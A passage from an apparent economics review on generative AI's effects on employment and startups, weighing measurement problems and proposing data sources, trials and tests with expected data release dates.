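Esposito and Zhang emphasize the ratio of 1.09 and conclude that labor in new job titles roughly matched relative losses elsewhere. That comparison can't show whether the economy as a whole gained work. The shortfalls in slow-growing occupations always equal the extra growth in fast-growing ones, because both are measured against the same total. A country that lost half its jobs could still have a ratio above one. Neither version isolates automation, since a mining job lost to cheap imports counts the same as one lost to a machine. Esposito and Zhang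 acknowledge that the figure isn't an estimate of automation's effect.

The amount of new work is also uncertain, because two methods of counting it show opposite trends between 1990 and 2000. In one dataset, job titles added during the previous decade accounted for 3.8% of labor in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin compared different editions of the job-title lists and found a fall from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same period.

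The hours AI displaces are the hardest part to measure, because they depend on how long people would have worked without the technology. Job titles can also hide the change. A lawyer who stops drafting contracts and starts checking AI drafts has lost some tasks and gained others without changing jobs. Much of the new work may also be on contract. Esposito and Zhang cite a *New York Times* report that one supplier of AI training data paid about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $133 each a day, but it doesn't show how many hours they worked.

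### From broad questions to better data

Chalmers and colleagues set out an early research agenda in 2020, before generative AI was in wide use. They asked what happens when a handful of employees run a company with a huge number of customers, since losing any one employee could stop an essential part of the business. They also asked who would receive the profits and what would happen to ordinary small firms far from technology centers. They expected a shortage of AI specialists to hold startups back, because large companies could pay more. The shortage is less pressing for a founder who can now subscribe to a chatbot, but the questions about profits and ordinary small firms remain largely open.

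More recent proposals focus on data, starting with direct measures of AI use. Firms in the same industry may differ widely in how much AI they use, so these measures could help separate AI's effect from that of remote work. The Upjohn Institute's *Employment Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a research award, made in March, for a study using new data on adoption at individual firms. Denmark already has similar data on workers. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard that used Danish administrative records and ruled out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after adoption.

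Census researchers have also tried identifying AI businesses from what founders write on their applications. According to Esposito and Zhang, the number of applicants planning to develop or use AI jumped in 2023, and they were more likely than others to become employers. The method could give an early signal each month, although it misses founders who use AI without mentioning it.

Some improvements would take very little work. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* scores 81 industries by how much AI helps with founding a company, but publishes only the top and bottom 20. Esposito and Zhang have asked for the full list, which would let them compare industries within the same sector.

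More randomized trials would help to separate AI's effect from everything else that has happened since 2022, but they would have to be large. Suppose the standard deviation of the number of staff at startups is about equal to the average, and half of the startups receive the training. A trial with 515 startups, the size of the one by Kim and colleagues, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 25% in average staff. Detecting a 3% difference, the size of AI's estimated effect at a typical existing startup, would take about 35,000 startups. Adjusting for each startup's initial size would reduce that number considerably. Trials should also count employees and contractors directly for at least two years.

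Payroll and payments companies could combine their records to help show whether startups are replacing employees with contractors or with AI. If a startup's payroll falls by $100,000 while its payments to contractors rise by $80,000, most of the work has probably moved to contractors. If payroll falls and spending on AI rises, but payments to contractors don't, AI has more likely replaced the employees.

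The most useful step for tracking robots would be another Census survey that reports robot use by firm age and separates rented machines from owned ones. International comparisons need common definitions. The Chinese study of new firms measured registered capital, while most American studies measure employees, so a difference between their results might come from the measure rather than the country.

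### Observations that would separate the explanations

Most of the tests below compare exposed industries with less exposed ones. The dates again depend on the agencies keeping to their recent timetables.

| Hypothesis | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | When the data should exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI delays first hires without preventing them | Fewer 2024 applicants than similar earlier ones have a payroll after four quarters, but as many do after eight | The share is still lower after eight quarters, or never falls | Late 2027 for four quarters, late 2028 for eight |
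| AI increases the number of employer firms | New employer firms grow faster where AI use is higher, among industries equally suited to remote work | Applications rise but new employer firms don't | Autumn 2028, for firms that are new in March 2026 |
| Additional firms make up for smaller ones | Total jobs at new firms hold up, and about 80% remain after five years | Total jobs fall, or too few remain to match earlier years | Autumn 2031, for firms that were new in March 2024 |
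| Job losses come before gains | Openings add more jobs in exposed industries by the end of 2029 | Losses continue and openings show no gain | Mid-2030 |
| AI also takes over the new work | Each year's startups use fewer paid hours per dollar of sales, including contractors' hours | Hours per dollar of sales stop falling | No public source; private companies could start now |
| Rental brings robots to startups | Young firms use more robots, mostly rented | Robot use stays concentrated in large firms | Depends on a new survey |

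The test of delayed hiring is the most practical because the Census Bureau already tracks how many applicants have a payroll after four quarters and after eight. Suppose that among similar applicants, the figures used to be 10 in 100 and 14 in 100. If they become 8 and 14, founders are hiring later. If they become 8 and 11, some have probably stopped hiring altogether, though a few may be waiting more than two years.

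The timing argument is harder to test with industry totals, so occupation figures may provide a test sooner. Esposito and Zhang cite Revelio Labs' tracker, which showed that by August 2026 employment in the most exposed occupations was 7% lower than in the least exposed. If the argument is right, jobs at new firms in the same industries should eventually increase. If the gap keeps widening and those jobs don't appear, the losses are probably not just a temporary stage before a recovery.

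Another drawback of waiting until 2031 for the five-year results is that firms that were new in March 2024 started with much weaker AI than founders have now. The figures for March 2026, due in autumn 2028, will show what share of those firms' jobs lasted two years. Comparing that with the two-year share for firms founded in the late 2010s would give an earlier but less certain answer.
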